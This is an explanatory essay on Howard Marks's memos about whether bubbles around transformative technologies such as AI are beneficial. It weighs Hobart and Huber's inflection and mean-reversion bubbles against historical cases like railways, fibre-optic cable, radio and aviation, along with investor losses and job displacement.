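# Howard Marks on whether bubbles around transformative technologies such as AI are beneficial

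## Howard Marks and the two kinds of bubble

Howard Marks is an American investor who co-founded Oaktree Capital Management, a firm that mostly lends to companies or buys their debt. He has written memos about markets to his clients since about 1990, and Oaktree now posts most of them publicly. In December 2025 he wrote *Is It a Bubble?* (Marks, 2025), about the fear that investment in artificial intelligence (AI) had produced a bubble. In it he also considered what is good about bubbles, drawing on a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, who hold that some bubbles pay for real technological change while others mostly do damage. Marks accepted this distinction and added that both kinds destroy investors' wealth.

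Marks owes his reputation on bubbles largely to two warnings. In January 2000 he published "bubble.com", a memo about what he saw as irrational behaviour over technology, internet and e-commerce shares, which began to collapse around the middle of that year. The memo drew responses from readers, after almost ten years of memos that had drawn none. In 2005–07 he wrote about how little investors feared risk and how easily crazy deals got done, and the global financial crisis followed. Two successful warnings, which Marks selected himself, are weak evidence of skill at forecasting, and he doesn't claim to have it. He writes that he had no expertise in the internet or mortgage securities, and that most of the value lay in describing foolish behaviour, without insisting that it amounted to a bubble.

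The habit goes back to Marks's first job, which he recalls in *On Bubble Watch*, a memo Oaktree Capital published in January 2025 for the twenty-fifth anniversary of "bubble.com". In September 1969 he joined the research department of First National City Bank (now Citi), which invested mainly in the "Nifty Fifty", the shares of the fastest-growing companies in America. Anyone who bought them on his first day and held them for five years lost well over 90%. Several of the companies ran into trouble, but most of the loss came from a fall in what investors would pay for a given level of earnings. In many cases, the share price fell from 60–90 times annual earnings to 6–9 times.

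### What Marks means by a bubble

That story rests on the difference between price and intrinsic value, which is what an asset is worth based on the money it is expected to earn. Marks gives the example of a company that will earn $1 million next year and then close, for which a sensible buyer would pay a little under $1 million. Most companies go on earning, so a share is worth the sum of all its future earnings, with each year's amount discounted because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. By this measure, a buyer who pays 16 times earnings, roughly the average for large American companies since the Second World War, is paying for more than twenty years of profits. The price is whatever somebody will pay now. It can move a long way while expected earnings barely change, which Marks attributes essentially to investors' psychology.

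Howard Marks, the co-founder of Oaktree Capital, diagnoses bubbles by investors' psychology. He calls a bubble "more a state of mind than a quantitative calculation." It is a temporary mania in which people adore certain companies, believe they can't fail, fear being left out while others get rich, and end up convinced that no price is too high. He considers that last belief the most important sign. It can take hold in a new industry because there are no past valuations to show that shares are unusually expensive. The enthusiasts may still be right about the technology. Investors in the late 1990s correctly believed the internet would change the world, but the vast majority of the internet companies that soared in those years ended up worthless.

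Marks offers no threshold at which optimism becomes irrational. He calls it a matter of judgement and acknowledges that his own is limited. He stopped analysing shares nearly five decades ago, calls himself "no techie", and says he knows no more about AI than most generalist investors.

Those limits shape how Marks approaches AI. He splits the question "Is there a bubble in AI?" into whether the companies in the industry are behaving as people do in a bubble and whether investors are. He declines to rule on the companies, since he has "absolutely no ability" to say whether their aggressive behaviour is justified, and he tries to stick mainly to the financial side. The two questions are hard to separate, because an AI company's intrinsic value depends on what its spending will eventually earn. Someone who cannot judge the spending cannot say with much confidence how far the share price exceeds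 that value. They can still assess the mood of the buyers, which Marks has always studied.

### Inflection and mean reversion

Marks credits the distinction between two kinds of bubble to *The Benefits of Bubbles*, which Ben Thompson, a writer on the business of technology, published in the newsletter Stratechery on 5 November 2025. It quotes at length from Hobart, who writes a finance newsletter, and Huber, a writer and investor. Their book, *Boom*, came out in 2024. Thompson calls the good kind "inflection bubbles" and the much more damaging kind "mean-reversion bubbles", and gives the subprime mortgage bubble of the 2000s as his example of the second.

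Marks classes the South Sea Company, portfolio insurance and subprime mortgage securities as mean-reversion bubbles. Shares in the South Sea Company soared in London in 1720 on the promise of a trading monopoly, then crashed. Portfolio insurance was a 1980s technique that was supposed to limit losses by selling as the market fell, and subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. He says people bought into all three for returns without risk, and nobody expected them to improve the lot of mankind. He classes railways and the internet as inflection bubbles, after which the world does not go back to its earlier state.

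The book, as quoted by Stratechery, defines an inflection bubble more narrowly, as one in which investors "decide that the future will be meaningfully different from the past" and trade on that belief. Amazon's backers, for example, were betting on a shop with unlimited selection, tailored to each customer's tastes, rather than a slightly better bookshop. Hobart and Huber write that a mean-reversion bubble concerns the digits after the decimal point, while an inflection bubble concerns orders of magnitude.

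Marks writes that Hobart and Huber chose the name "mean-reversion bubbles" "presumably" because nobody expects the underlying development to move the world forward. That is a fair guess but slightly off, because the name describes the buyers' bet that the past is a good guide. When McKenzie asked in *Boom, busts, and long term progress with Byrne Hobart* whether some manias are just manias, Hobart described bubbles that rest on regression to the mean or on "pure extrapolation of history". In these bubbles, people get excited about having more of what they already have, working the same way but a little better.

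Hobart illustrates the idea with housing. Lenders had a great deal of data on house prices and mortgages. Nobody could predict whether one weak borrower would default, but the average default rate across a large pool of loans looked predictable. Bankers could then cut the pool into slices, assign the earliest losses to one group of investors and the next losses to another, and sell the top slice as very safe. The arithmetic holds as long as new loans resemble the loans in the data. But once lenders could sell any loan they made into such pools, they began lending to people who could not have borrowed before, and the old default rates no longer described the new borrowers.

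Marks's account of the subprime bubble is almost the opposite of Hobart's. Marks groups subprime securities with tulips and dot-coms as new things with no history to restrain investors' imagination, while Hobart thinks investors relied too much on history. Both can be right, because the securities were new even though investors had old records of house prices. But the difference explains why Marks needs another way to separate good bubbles from bad ones. Newness can't distinguish them if it is behind every bubble. He already sorted bubbles by whether the novelty behind them was financial or technological, and he reads Hobart and Huber's terms as labels for those two kinds.

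The book's definition and Marks's gloss classify a bubble differently when its grand vision fails. Suppose investors pour money into a machine that they sincerely think will remake the world, and it never works. By the book's definition, that is still an inflection bubble; Arena Magazine's *Bubbling Up*, a review of *Boom*, remarks that such visions "sometimes" work out, which implies that others don't. By Marks's gloss, it can't be one, since the world went back to where it was. But if a bubble counts as an inflection bubble only when it leaves progress behind, then "inflection bubbles bring progress" is true by definition and gives an investor no information about the next one. Under the book's definition, whether inflection bubbles bring progress remains an open question.

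### Telling the kinds apart in time

It is hard to know in advance whether a boom is a bubble. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) counts a boom as a bubble only if a crash then wipes out the gains, so by its definition nobody can identify a bubble until it is over. The paper finds 394 overlapping three-year periods in which American shares rose by at least half. Within five years, 144 of them were followed by another rise of the same size and 50 by a full reversal. Because the periods overlap, the same crash is counted many times, and the sample of the largest booms includes only a handful of events. Greenwood, Shleifer and You, who studied single industries, found that a sharp rise does not on average lead to unusually poor returns but does make a crash substantially more likely.

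Marks's psychological signs have the advantage of being visible during a mania, but people can easily read them differently a few months later. Thompson wrote flatly in November 2025 that AI was a bubble. By March 2026, in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), he no longer thought so, and he joked that his change of mind might be the best evidence of a bubble.

Bubbles are easier to classify by the book's definitions than by Marks's. One can ask buyers what they are betting on, and they often write it down. In an earlier essay for the venture-capital firm a16z, Hobart points out that investors use an investment memorandum to spell out the future that would justify the price. Marks's definitions require a forecast of whether the technology will last if one wants to apply them before the bubble ends.

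Financing gives another early clue. According to Arena Magazine, Hobart and Huber hold that mean-reversion bubbles run on borrowed money and inflection bubbles on equity, which is money from shareholders that doesn't have to be repaid. When prices fall, borrowers must sell to repay their loans, which pushes prices down further and spreads the losses to lenders. Shareholders lose money too, but their losses don't set off this chain.

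Debt seems to be a decent guide to how badly a crash will hurt, but a poor one to what will remain afterwards. Stratechery notes that the losses on dot-com companies were mostly equity, while the telecom firms that laid fibre-optic cable in the same boom borrowed heavily and went bankrupt. Yet those firms left the cable that carries today's internet. The 1920s boom also combined debt with useful investment. Hobart told Jordan McGillis of *City Journal* that investors then were "genuinely and correctly optimistic" about electrification, and that some of the electric utilities' growth came from massive borrowing.

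Even the housing bubble, the usual example of the bad kind, is hard to classify. In an essay for a16z, Hobart credits it with some upside because it added to the stock of homes, and Hobart and Huber (2024) cite with approval a list of bubbles with "undeniable upsides" that includes housing, telegraphs and railways. A patient historian can find some benefit after almost any bubble. The two kinds look more like the ends of a scale, and neither Marks nor Hobart and Huber say how much lasting benefit a bubble must leave to count as the good kind.

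### Does the book redefine the word?

Peter McCluskey makes a more basic complaint in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*. He finds the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", but partly because Hobart and Huber redefine "bubble" in ways that help make it true. Their bubbles include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings, and "filter bubbles", groups whose members shut out the opinions of outsiders. McCluskey's examples of filter bubbles range from the QAnon conspiracy theory to the vaccine maker Moderna. Goldstein (2025), in *How Bubbles Power Breakthroughs*, likewise tells listeners that Hobart largely uses the word to mean social bubbles. Hobart's own earlier essay applies it even to marriage.

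Hobart's answer, as he told Goldstein, is that the bomb project had a bubble's feedback loop, because the more seriously some physicists took it, the more seriously others did. He also told McGillis that megaprojects and financial bubbles both pack money and talent into a short time, so that people can try many approaches at once. The Manhattan Project ran several methods of producing bomb material side by side because nobody knew which would work.

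The Manhattan Project does resemble a bubble, but it lacked what makes financial bubbles objectionable. It had no share price to rise above intrinsic value and no savers who bought at the top. Its success is evidence that lavish, hurried funding can work, but not that overpriced shares are a good way to supply it. If anything, it suggests that a determined government can manage without them. Arena Magazine reports that Hobart and Huber also think people often fail to recognise successful bubbles as bubbles. That may be true, but it also makes it easy for anyone looking for successful bubbles to relabel other successes as bubbles.

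The word "bubble" has a workable definition, even if one could object that its meaning was never fixed. Quinn and Turner's *Boom and Bust* quotes the economist Eugene Fama, who says that the word drives him nuts and that nobody has formally defined it, but the book then borrows a definition from the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. That definition is based on the movement of prices, and most readers of the financial pages would recognise it.

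The best reply to McCluskey accepts the ordinary meaning of "bubble" and drops the megaprojects, which leaves much of the argument intact. Hobart and Huber note that a quarter of the American railway system was in bankruptcy by 1894, but the tracks were still there. Morck (2021), by the economist Randall Morck, makes the general case for bubbles in this ordinary sense. It starts from the finding that corporate research earns society several times what it earns the company that pays for it, so companies chronically do too little of it. A stock-market mania works against this by putting a lot of money into a fashionable technology, so a society might benefit from tolerating manias even though many investors lose. That depends on a big assumption, that the mania puts enough extra money into innovation to make up for the shortfall. Marks can accept all this because he writes only about price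 bubbles and doesn't rely on the Manhattan Project.

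## How a bubble can speed up a new technology

Overpriced shares make it easier for a company to fund what it wants to build, because it can raise a lot of money by selling a small stake. Hobart and Huber argue that a mania also changes which projects people attempt, how many they attempt at once, and whether the separate parts of a new technology arrive together.

### The argument in *Boom*

In a passage of *Boom* that Marks quotes at length, Hobart and Huber note that new technologies rarely arrive fully formed. They grow out of false starts and failures, so they should come sooner if people get through the failures faster. A bubble supplies enough money to run many experiments at once. Suppose a problem has ten plausible solutions, only one of which works, and each takes two years to test. Testing them one after another takes eleven years on average, while testing all ten together takes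 two. Testing them together wastes money, because it always means paying for ten tests instead of five or six on average. But Hobart told McGillis that with the slower approach, money and enthusiasm may run out before anyone reaches the solution that works. The example slightly overstates the bubble's advantage, because it assumes that nobody learns from one failure how to improve the next attempt.

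There still have to be customers who want to pay for all this, and many new products are useless until another company builds something to go with them. In Lux Capital's *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress*, an interview with both authors, Hobart gives the example of cars and petrol. The first petrol station in a town made people there want cars, while carmakers expanded because they assumed stations would follow.

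Suppose a carmaker and a petrol company must each spend $10 million, and each gets $15 million back if the other builds too and nothing if it doesn't. Building is worthwhile on average only if the other company is more than two-thirds likely to build. If each company puts the chance at one-half, neither builds, although both would profit if they did. A mania can solve this by convincing each company that the other will build. This change of belief is enough because each company wants to build as long as the other does. Hobart described such a case to McGillis as escaping the prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by backing out whatever the other does. The argument is therefore stronger than Hobart's version, provided that customers turn up, but if they don't, the same change of belief ruins both companies.

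Hobart and Huber see this pattern in the dot-com years. Internet providers and search engines made online shops more viable. The shops encouraged businesses funded by advertising, whose free content gave people another reason to pay for an internet connection.

As enthusiasm builds, the fear of missing out draws in more people. Hobart and Huber call this fear "sometimes a healthy instinct". Hobart told McGillis that people deciding where to spend their time and talent should fear missing out above all, because they might work on a footnote while their friends make history. This defence applies better to workers than to savers, because an engineer who joins a start-up that fails at least gains experience, unlike a saver who bought its shares at the top.

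Huber adds that bubbles raise a whole society's tolerance for risk. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Do We Need More Bubbles?* quotes the book as saying that bubbles "decouple investment from purely rational, backward-looking expectations of economic return." A new technology has no past returns, so investors who require them will never fund it. Dropping that requirement lets investors fund new technologies, but they will also make many bad investments.

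The last step is to build before there is any demand. Hobart's example is the personal computer. Software companies wrote programs that needed faster machines than existed, and chip companies designed chips more powerful than existing software needed, each trusting the other to deliver on time. He treats this long run of progress as a kind of bubble. But Microsoft and Intel could trust each other because they had delivered before, and overpriced shares had little to do with it. This suggests that companies can sometimes coordinate without a mania.

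### Perez and the crash

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, argues that the crash plays a role too. In Stratechery's summary of her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, a revolution begins with an installation phase, in which speculators pay for necessary but often unprofitable infrastructure. Then the bubble bursts, and in the deployment period that follows, people use the infrastructure widely. Perez notes similar crashes in the Industrial Revolution, railways, electricity and the car.

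A crash can help by making infrastructure cheap, provided the infrastructure is still usable after its first owner fails. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 8% to build a network, so it owes $80 million a year in interest. If it goes bankrupt and a buyer borrows $100 million at the same rate to purchase the network, the buyer owes only $8 million a year and can charge customers far less. The original lenders have in effect paid for the discount. Ben Thompson argues that this happened with fibre-optic cable, which "basically existed for free" once the companies that laid it had failed.

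Thompson combines the two theories, saying that Perez explains how bubbles install physical capacity, while Hobart and Huber explain how they create "cognitive capacity", the know-how that comes from many people working on connected problems at once. One of his examples is a function that Microsoft added to its Internet Explorer browser in 1999, while competing with Netscape. It let a web page fetch new data without reloading, which made it practical to do real work in a browser. Another is Google's decision to run everything on cheap standard computers and free software when many start-ups were buying expensive servers from Sun. Microsoft could have afforded its invention without a bubble, though Netscape might then have been a smaller threat. In *Frothiness and the Future*, Thompson says such benefits are "what drives humanity forward".

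Marks argues that if people stayed patient, prudent, analytical and insistent on value, new technologies would take many years and perhaps decades to build out. The hysteria of a bubble, he writes, compresses this into a very short period, with some of the money going into life-changing winners and a lot of it "being incinerated". He agrees with Hobart and Huber that some bubbles accelerate progress, and disagrees only with the idea that investors should be happy to pay for it. But he doesn't estimate how long the patient route would have taken for any particular technology, so the claim that it could take decades needs checking against actual cases.

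### Railways and optical fibre

American companies laid more than 30,000 miles of track in the years after the Civil War, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, and the era's two cycles of boom and bust ended in the depressions of 1873 and 1893. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, draws on an 1885 study by Arthur Hadley to explain why the tracks outlasted the bankruptcies. A railway's right of way then had no other use, so an insolvent line came out of bankruptcy with less debt and went on competing. This fits Perez's account, but the years after the crash weren't smooth. Crowded routes such as New York to Chicago kept more lines than they could support, the companies colluded to limit competition, and the government eventually regulated them. Telecom companies later ran fibre along the routes, a use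 no Victorian investor could have foreseen. Qwest, one of the biggest network builders of the 1990s, began as a division of the Southern Pacific Railroad.

The investment blog A Wealth of Common Sense gives a popular set of figures for fibre without citing a source: telecom companies laid more than 80 million miles of cable, 85% of it was still unused in late 2005, and the cost of bandwidth fell by 90% within four years of the bubble's end.

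The figure of 80 million miles only makes sense if it counts individual glass strands, so that one mile of cable with a hundred strands counts as a hundred miles of fibre. Counted that way, the figure is plausible. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites an estimate that companies installed 19 million miles of fibre in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000. Four or five years at that pace would come to about 80 million.

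Hogendorn counted the routes using company filings, regulators' surveys and network maps. The national networks' reported route miles nearly quadrupled, from 104,444 in 1996 to 396,125 in 2001. But companies were swapping and leasing space along each other's routes, and each counted the shared miles as part of its own network. The miles they actually owned roughly doubled, from 100,943 to 210,516. Hogendorn concludes that the physical building was fairly moderate and that the excess lay in the sharing, which put too many competitors on the same routes. This conclusion covers national routes, not the number of strands along them or the regional networks that held most of the country's fibre. If the building was close to what demand could justify, it didn't need irrational investors, which weakens the theory that bubbles are useful.

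The unused share was, if anything, higher at first. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in 2001 that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, and The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) also put the unused share at 95%. These figures exaggerate the waste. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that carriers deliberately left plenty of room for growth. Building a city network could cost $1 million a mile or more, so it made sense to install spare strands while the street was open.

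Some of the spare fibre found buyers, as Perez's theory predicts. *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006) describes how FiberCo, a subsidiary of the research network Internet2, helped universities and researchers acquire over 10,000 route miles of unused fibre at very low prices. Danny Crichton, who interviewed Hobart and Huber for Lux Capital, goes further and says that people eventually used all of it. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied internet traffic since the boom, disagrees in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023). He thinks much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried a signal, because better fibre came on the market. Carriers commonly buried four pipes and filled one, and at least some of them later pulled the newer fibre through the empty pipes. He says he would love to see real data on this. If he is right, part of the bubble's lasting benefit came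 from the pipes rather than the fibre.

The fall in prices is better documented. Wired (2004) reported figures from the research firm TeleGeography showing that the average price of capacity between American cities had fallen 55% in a year, even though internet traffic had more than doubled worldwide. A fall of 44% a year for four years comes to 90%, so the popular figure is believable. But prices would have fallen a long way even without the glut, because equipment makers had learned to send far more data down each strand.

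The fibre boom is weak support for the idea that manias bring the parts of a technology together. Companies overspent on long-distance lines and ran out of money before they could build the "last mile" to homes and businesses. The Seattle Times describes a salon that had lost business while crews dug up its street 28 times since 1990, and that still had no connection. The industry's shared vision was also wrong, since according to Odlyzko it talked of traffic growing by 1,000% a year when the actual rate was about 100%.

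### Would it have come anyway?

Crichton says that telecom companies probably could have waited until 2004 or 2005 to build the networks. If so, the mania got the cables built about five years earlier but sped up their use by much less, since most of them went unused in the meantime. He argues that YouTube would not exist without them, but YouTube started in 2005, about when he thinks a more patient industry could have been building them. The better argument for the bubble is probably that it lowered prices, because patient builders would have charged enough to recover their investment.

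At least one builder, Global Crossing, was fairly patient. It planned its transatlantic cable on the accurate assumption that demand would double every year. Odlyzko says it failed largely because many competitors, inspired by the myth of much faster growth, obtained the ships, permits and undersea fibre that it had expected to be scarce. It also expanded too far on land. The mania helped destroy a company that had forecast demand correctly, although the boom may also have made it easier for the company to raise money.

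Mania was only part of what drove the investment. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to changes in technology and regulation, which would have attracted a good deal of money from sober investors too. Fast adoption may even cause bubbles, rather than the other way around. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a model by Pástor and Veronesi in which highly uncertain, quickly adopted technologies are prone to bubbles. If fast adoption produces bubbles, a list of great technologies that came with bubbles would look much the same whether or not the bubbles sped anything up.

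Thompson gives an example of heavy spending without a bubble. Since late 2020, Meta's virtual-reality division has reported $83.2 billion in costs and $10.8 billion in revenue, with little to show for it. In Stratechery, he wonders whether many start-ups would have achieved more. They might have, and the example does suggest that money isn't enough without many independent attempts. But the technology may not be ready, in which case a bubble would have lost the money faster.

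Goetzmann and colleagues went beyond such anecdotes by examining 52 booms in American industries between 1871 and 1938, and 48 between 1926 and 2024. In each, an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by a wide margin. Like Greenwood, Shleifer and You, they found that prices levelled off on average after such a rise. Further booms became more likely, as did crashes. This is evidence against the view that every new technology must go through a crash, since an industry can attract a lot of money and keep most of its value. But the data cover only share prices, not inventions or gains to customers, so they don't show whether a boom that ruined its investors left behind something useful, such as a railway.

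*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) is the closest test of Hobart and Huber's mechanism. It followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004 to the end of 2010. Start-ups first funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day, held more patents, and had patents that later inventors cited more often. This pattern fits investors making bolder bets in hot markets rather than simply getting careless, which would have led to more failures without making the survivors any better than usual. The pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared the same investors in hot and cold markets, and it was especially strong among the most experienced investors.

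Hot markets might just be times when there are more exciting things to invest in. To separate the effect of money from that of opportunity, the study used the amount buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and other large investors often decide how much to put into private companies in total, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds tend to as well. This extra money also led venture investors to back riskier and more novel start-ups. The method fails if buyout fundraising predicts investors' appetite for risk two years later, which is possible.

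In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain why plentiful money might have this effect. Investors in a very novel company would like to put in a little, see whether the idea works, and then decide whether to continue. But if funding might dry up, a promising company could fail between rounds. Investors can protect it by putting in more at the start, but then they can no longer limit their loss to a small amount if the idea doesn't work. This tradeoff hurts the most novel companies most, so some of them may need a hot market to get started.

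This is good evidence that a boom changes what investors fund, which is a large part of what Hobart and Huber claim. It also supports the assumption behind Morck's case for manias, that some of the extra money goes into innovation. It is harder to say whether society benefits overall, because bigger successes don't guarantee a bigger total. If 100 start-ups from a cold market produce 20 successes worth $100 million each, and 100 from a hot market produce 12 worth $150 million each, the cold market's total is still $200 million higher. Patents are also a rough measure of public benefit, and a hot venture market isn't necessarily a bubble. The study doesn't estimate how much sooner any technology arrived, so Marks's "perhaps decades" remains a guess.

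## Why Marks says the good kind of bubble still destroys wealth

Hobart and Huber write that "not all bubbles destroy wealth and value", because some help bring about new technology. Marks restates this to say that mean-reversion bubbles destroy wealth, while inflection bubbles speed up progress, lay the foundation for a more prosperous future, "and they destroy wealth." He writes that the key for an investor is not to be one of the people who lose wealth.

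Marks attributes the disagreement to point of view. People who praise bubbles "crave technological progress" and are happy for investors to lose money on it. Investors, whom he calls "we", would also like the progress but don't want to throw away money to get it. Morningstar describes this as Marks taking aim at technology enthusiasts, which overstates the disagreement. Hobart and Huber know that many railways went bankrupt, and Marks agrees that railways changed the world for good. They differ because Hobart and Huber count everyone's gains and losses, while Marks counts mainly those of investors.

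Some investors can avoid the losses, but if all of them invested patiently and insisted on value, there would be no bubble to speed up progress. Anyone who benefits from the faster progress without losing money therefore depends on other investors being less careful.

### Where the losses come from

Marks blames the losses largely on newness. When a technology is new, nobody can tell how much it will change the world or how soon, so investors are easily too optimistic about its companies. They can lose money by misjudging the timing even if they are right about everything else. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $1,000 each once its technology catches on, and investors want a return of 10% a year. If they expect to wait five years, they can pay about $620 a share. If the wait turns out to be fifteen years, they should have paid only about $240.

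Investors also have to be right about several things at once. Marks points out in *A Layman Thinks About AI*, a memo of November 2026, that someone with a 60% chance of being right about each of four independent questions has only a 13% chance of being right about all four. For AI he lists six: how the technology evolves, how much computing power people want, how competition develops, who benefits, whether finance is available, and when all this happens. At the same odds, the chance of being right about all six is below 5%. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the questions aren't really independent and an investor can be wrong about some of them and still make money.

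Picking the winning companies is hard even in an industry that obviously matters. Marks quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who said in 1999 that the car was probably the most important invention of the first half of the twentieth century, yet only three of 2,000 car companies had survived. Someone who put equal sums into all 2,000 would have needed each survivor to grow almost 670-fold to break even if the rest became worthless. But larger rivals bought some of the others, such as Chevrolet and Dodge, so their owners got something back.

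Bob O'Leary, Oaktree's co-chief executive, argues in Marks's memo that shareholders who spread their money widely can still make enough on the eventual winner to cover their losses on the rest. Lenders can't, because the winner pays them only the agreed interest. But O'Leary adds that the shareholders' investments may not include the winner. People who backed early search engines such as Lycos could not have backed Google at the same time, because it came later.

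In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch describe eToys, an online toy shop whose chief executive expected traditional retailers to disappear and boasted in February 2000 that the company was losing money "fast on purpose" to build its brand. The stock market valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of toy shops. eToys went bankrupt the next year, and Toys "R" Us followed in 2017. The chief executive was right that the internet would hurt toy shops, but that didn't help anyone who had bought eToys shares.

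An important industry may not be very profitable for anyone. Suppose a machine cuts the cost of making a shirt from $10 to $7. If only one company has the machine, it can keep charging the old price and earn an extra $3 per shirt. If every company has it, they compete until the price falls by about $3, and customers get the whole benefit. Marks raises this possibility for both the companies that sell AI and those that use it. Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, go further and argue that technological revolutions almost never begin where they ultimately create wealth. They note that Gutenberg became insolvent and that the great railway fortunes went to men who never built a locomotive. Two cases can't establish "almost never", but they show that someone can build something important without getting rich from it.

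Radio in the 1920s was plainly a powerful technology, but nobody knew whether it would be used to promote department stores, broadcast sermons or sell advertisements. Goldfarb and Kirsch follow the shares of the leading company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), from $43 in January 1926 to a peak of $568 in September 1929 and then to $15 in 1932, 97% below the peak. Even allowing for dividends, the price didn't regain its peak until the 1960s, when RCA was making most of its money from television. Even someone who bought in January 1926 was down by almost two-thirds in 1932.

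Aviation shares fell 96% between May 1929 and May 1932. Charles Lindbergh's solo flight from New York to Paris in 1927 had encouraged heavy investment in the industry. In a passage Marks quotes, Goldfarb and Kirsch write that expert investors correctly saw the importance of air travel, but a "narrative of inevitability" largely drowned out their caution. The market then overestimated how soon the industry would become technically viable and profitable.

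Goldfarb and Kirsch trace technology bubbles to uncertainty, companies that depend on a single technology, a persuasive story, and inexperienced investors. Radio and aviation had all four. Companies that depend on one technology matter because they let people bet on it directly, and seeing a product every day makes the bet feel safe. In Smith Brain Trust's *Stop Investing in What You Know* (2019), Goldfarb warns against investing in something just because you use it.

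The two crashes make new technology look more dangerous than it was, because the whole American market collapsed in the same years. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 89% from its 1929 peak to its 1932 low, which would have reduced $100 to $11. RCA still did worse than the market, reducing $100 to less than $3.

### Lottery tickets

Marks also describes a way of reasoning that can make almost any new company look like a bargain. His example is Etched, a start-up that raised $120 million in 2024 to build chips specialised for transformers, the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models. Its chief executive said the company would die if transformers went away, but would be the biggest of all time if they stayed. Marks imagines a more modest success, in which Etched becomes worth $1 trillion, and assumes for simplicity that the $120 million buys the entire company. A 0.1%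 chance of $1 trillion is worth $1 billion on average, or about 8.3 times the stake. The bet would break even with a chance of about one in 8,300.

He calls this "lottery-ticket thinking", in which the dream of an enormous payoff compels people to take part in something that will almost certainly fail. The arithmetic is sound, and Marks says leading venture capitalists use it to great effect, but nobody can estimate such a small probability accurately. If the real chance is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the average payoff drops to $100 million, and the investor should expect to lose 17% of the stake. Investors can't tell these odds apart, because success just feels very unlikely in both cases and there are too few similar companies to compare.

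The other assumptions matter just as much. If success would make Etched worth $100 billion, a $120 million investment with a one in 1,000 chance of paying off loses money on average. It also loses money on average if success would make Etched worth $1 trillion but the $120 million buys only a tenth of the company.

Making many of these bets helps less than one might hope. An investor who spends $120 billion on 1,000 independent bets of this kind still has a 37% chance that none pays off. The odds also can't be this good for every company that makes such a pitch, because the economy has room for only so many trillion-dollar chipmakers. Investors who judge each pitch separately may miss this limit.

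### Who gets the money

When an investor loses money, someone else may have it. If one person buys a share from another for $100 and the price falls to $10, the buyer has lost $90, but the seller still has the $100, and no factory or cable has disappeared. Someone who held the share from before the mania until after it has lost only a paper gain.

A company wastes real resources when it spends investors' money on labour and materials for something nobody much needs. Economists call this malinvestment. Marks wrote in *AI Hurtles Ahead* (2026) that the rush to build infrastructure for every sweeping innovation has caused people to "malinvest" and destroy a lot of capital.

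As with fibre, a failed project can still be useful to its next owner. Marks says that a glut of data centres could bankrupt some of their owners, and that new owners might then buy the centres from lenders for pennies on the dollar. In an invented example, a company builds a data centre for $1 billion and hopes to earn 10% a year, or $100 million. Because there are too many data centres, it earns only $30 million a year and fails. A buyer then pays $200 million for the centre, so the same $30 million is a 15% return.

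The builder and its lenders have lost $800 million, but not all of that is waste. If investors want a 10% annual return, the centre's income of $30 million a year, continuing indefinitely, is worth $300 million. So $100 million of the loss is a transfer to the buyer, who paid that much less than the centre is worth. The other $700 million is the difference between what the centre cost to build and what its income is worth, and benefits to customers may offset some of that. If using the centre is worth $250 million more to them than they pay, the waste is $450 million.

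This example assumes that the data centre lasts. According to 金融界's *Bill Ackman深度拆解AI投资* (2026), the investor Bill Ackman says a data centre's buildings, power supply and cooling last 30 years or more, but its servers and network equipment last only five or six. If the buyer had to spend another $600 million on new servers, the total cost would be $800 million, and a 10% return would require $80 million a year instead of $20 million. The buyer of a failed data centre may therefore get a worse bargain than the buyer of a failed railway.

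An inflection bubble can therefore make society richer even though its investors lose money, if customers and later owners gain more than the builders waste. Marks's restatement is compatible with this.

### Costs to people who never invested

A bubble can hurt people who never owned a share as well as investors. When a building boom ends, construction workers lose their jobs, and shareholders who feel poorer spend less at other businesses. An article that Marks quotes blames the Great Depression on the bubble that radio and aviation helped inflate, though Marks notes that the Depression had many other causes. Milder recessions that follow a bubble may have other causes too, so the bubble may be responsible for only part of the harm.

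In a postscript to the December memo, Marks raises a separate concern, calling the outlook for employment "terrifying". He says he has trouble seeing where drivers, junior lawyers and others will find new work. He also doubts that government payments could replace the structure and self-respect that jobs give people. In February, he added that AI can put people out of work quickly, while finding and training for a new career takes years. He accepts that earlier inventions prompted similar fears and that new jobs appeared each time. He thinks it reasonable to extrapolate from this, but he isn't confident that new jobs will appear this time.

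Marks says the postscript has nothing to do with whether AI is a bubble. But one can infer that if a bubble makes a technology spread sooner, which Hobart and Huber count as a benefit, it may also make people lose their jobs sooner. Suppose a technology eliminates 10 million jobs, and up to 500,000 displaced workers a year can find new careers. If the losses are spread evenly over 30 years, about 330,000 people lose their jobs each year, and all of them find work. If the losses take five years, 2 million people lose their jobs each year, and 7.5 million are still out of work at the end.

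The inference depends on faster building leading to faster use, which doesn't always happen. Much of the fibre laid in the 1990s sat unused for years. But by February 2026 Marks had heard that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply. If so, new capacity would go into use quickly.

### Neither all-in nor all-out

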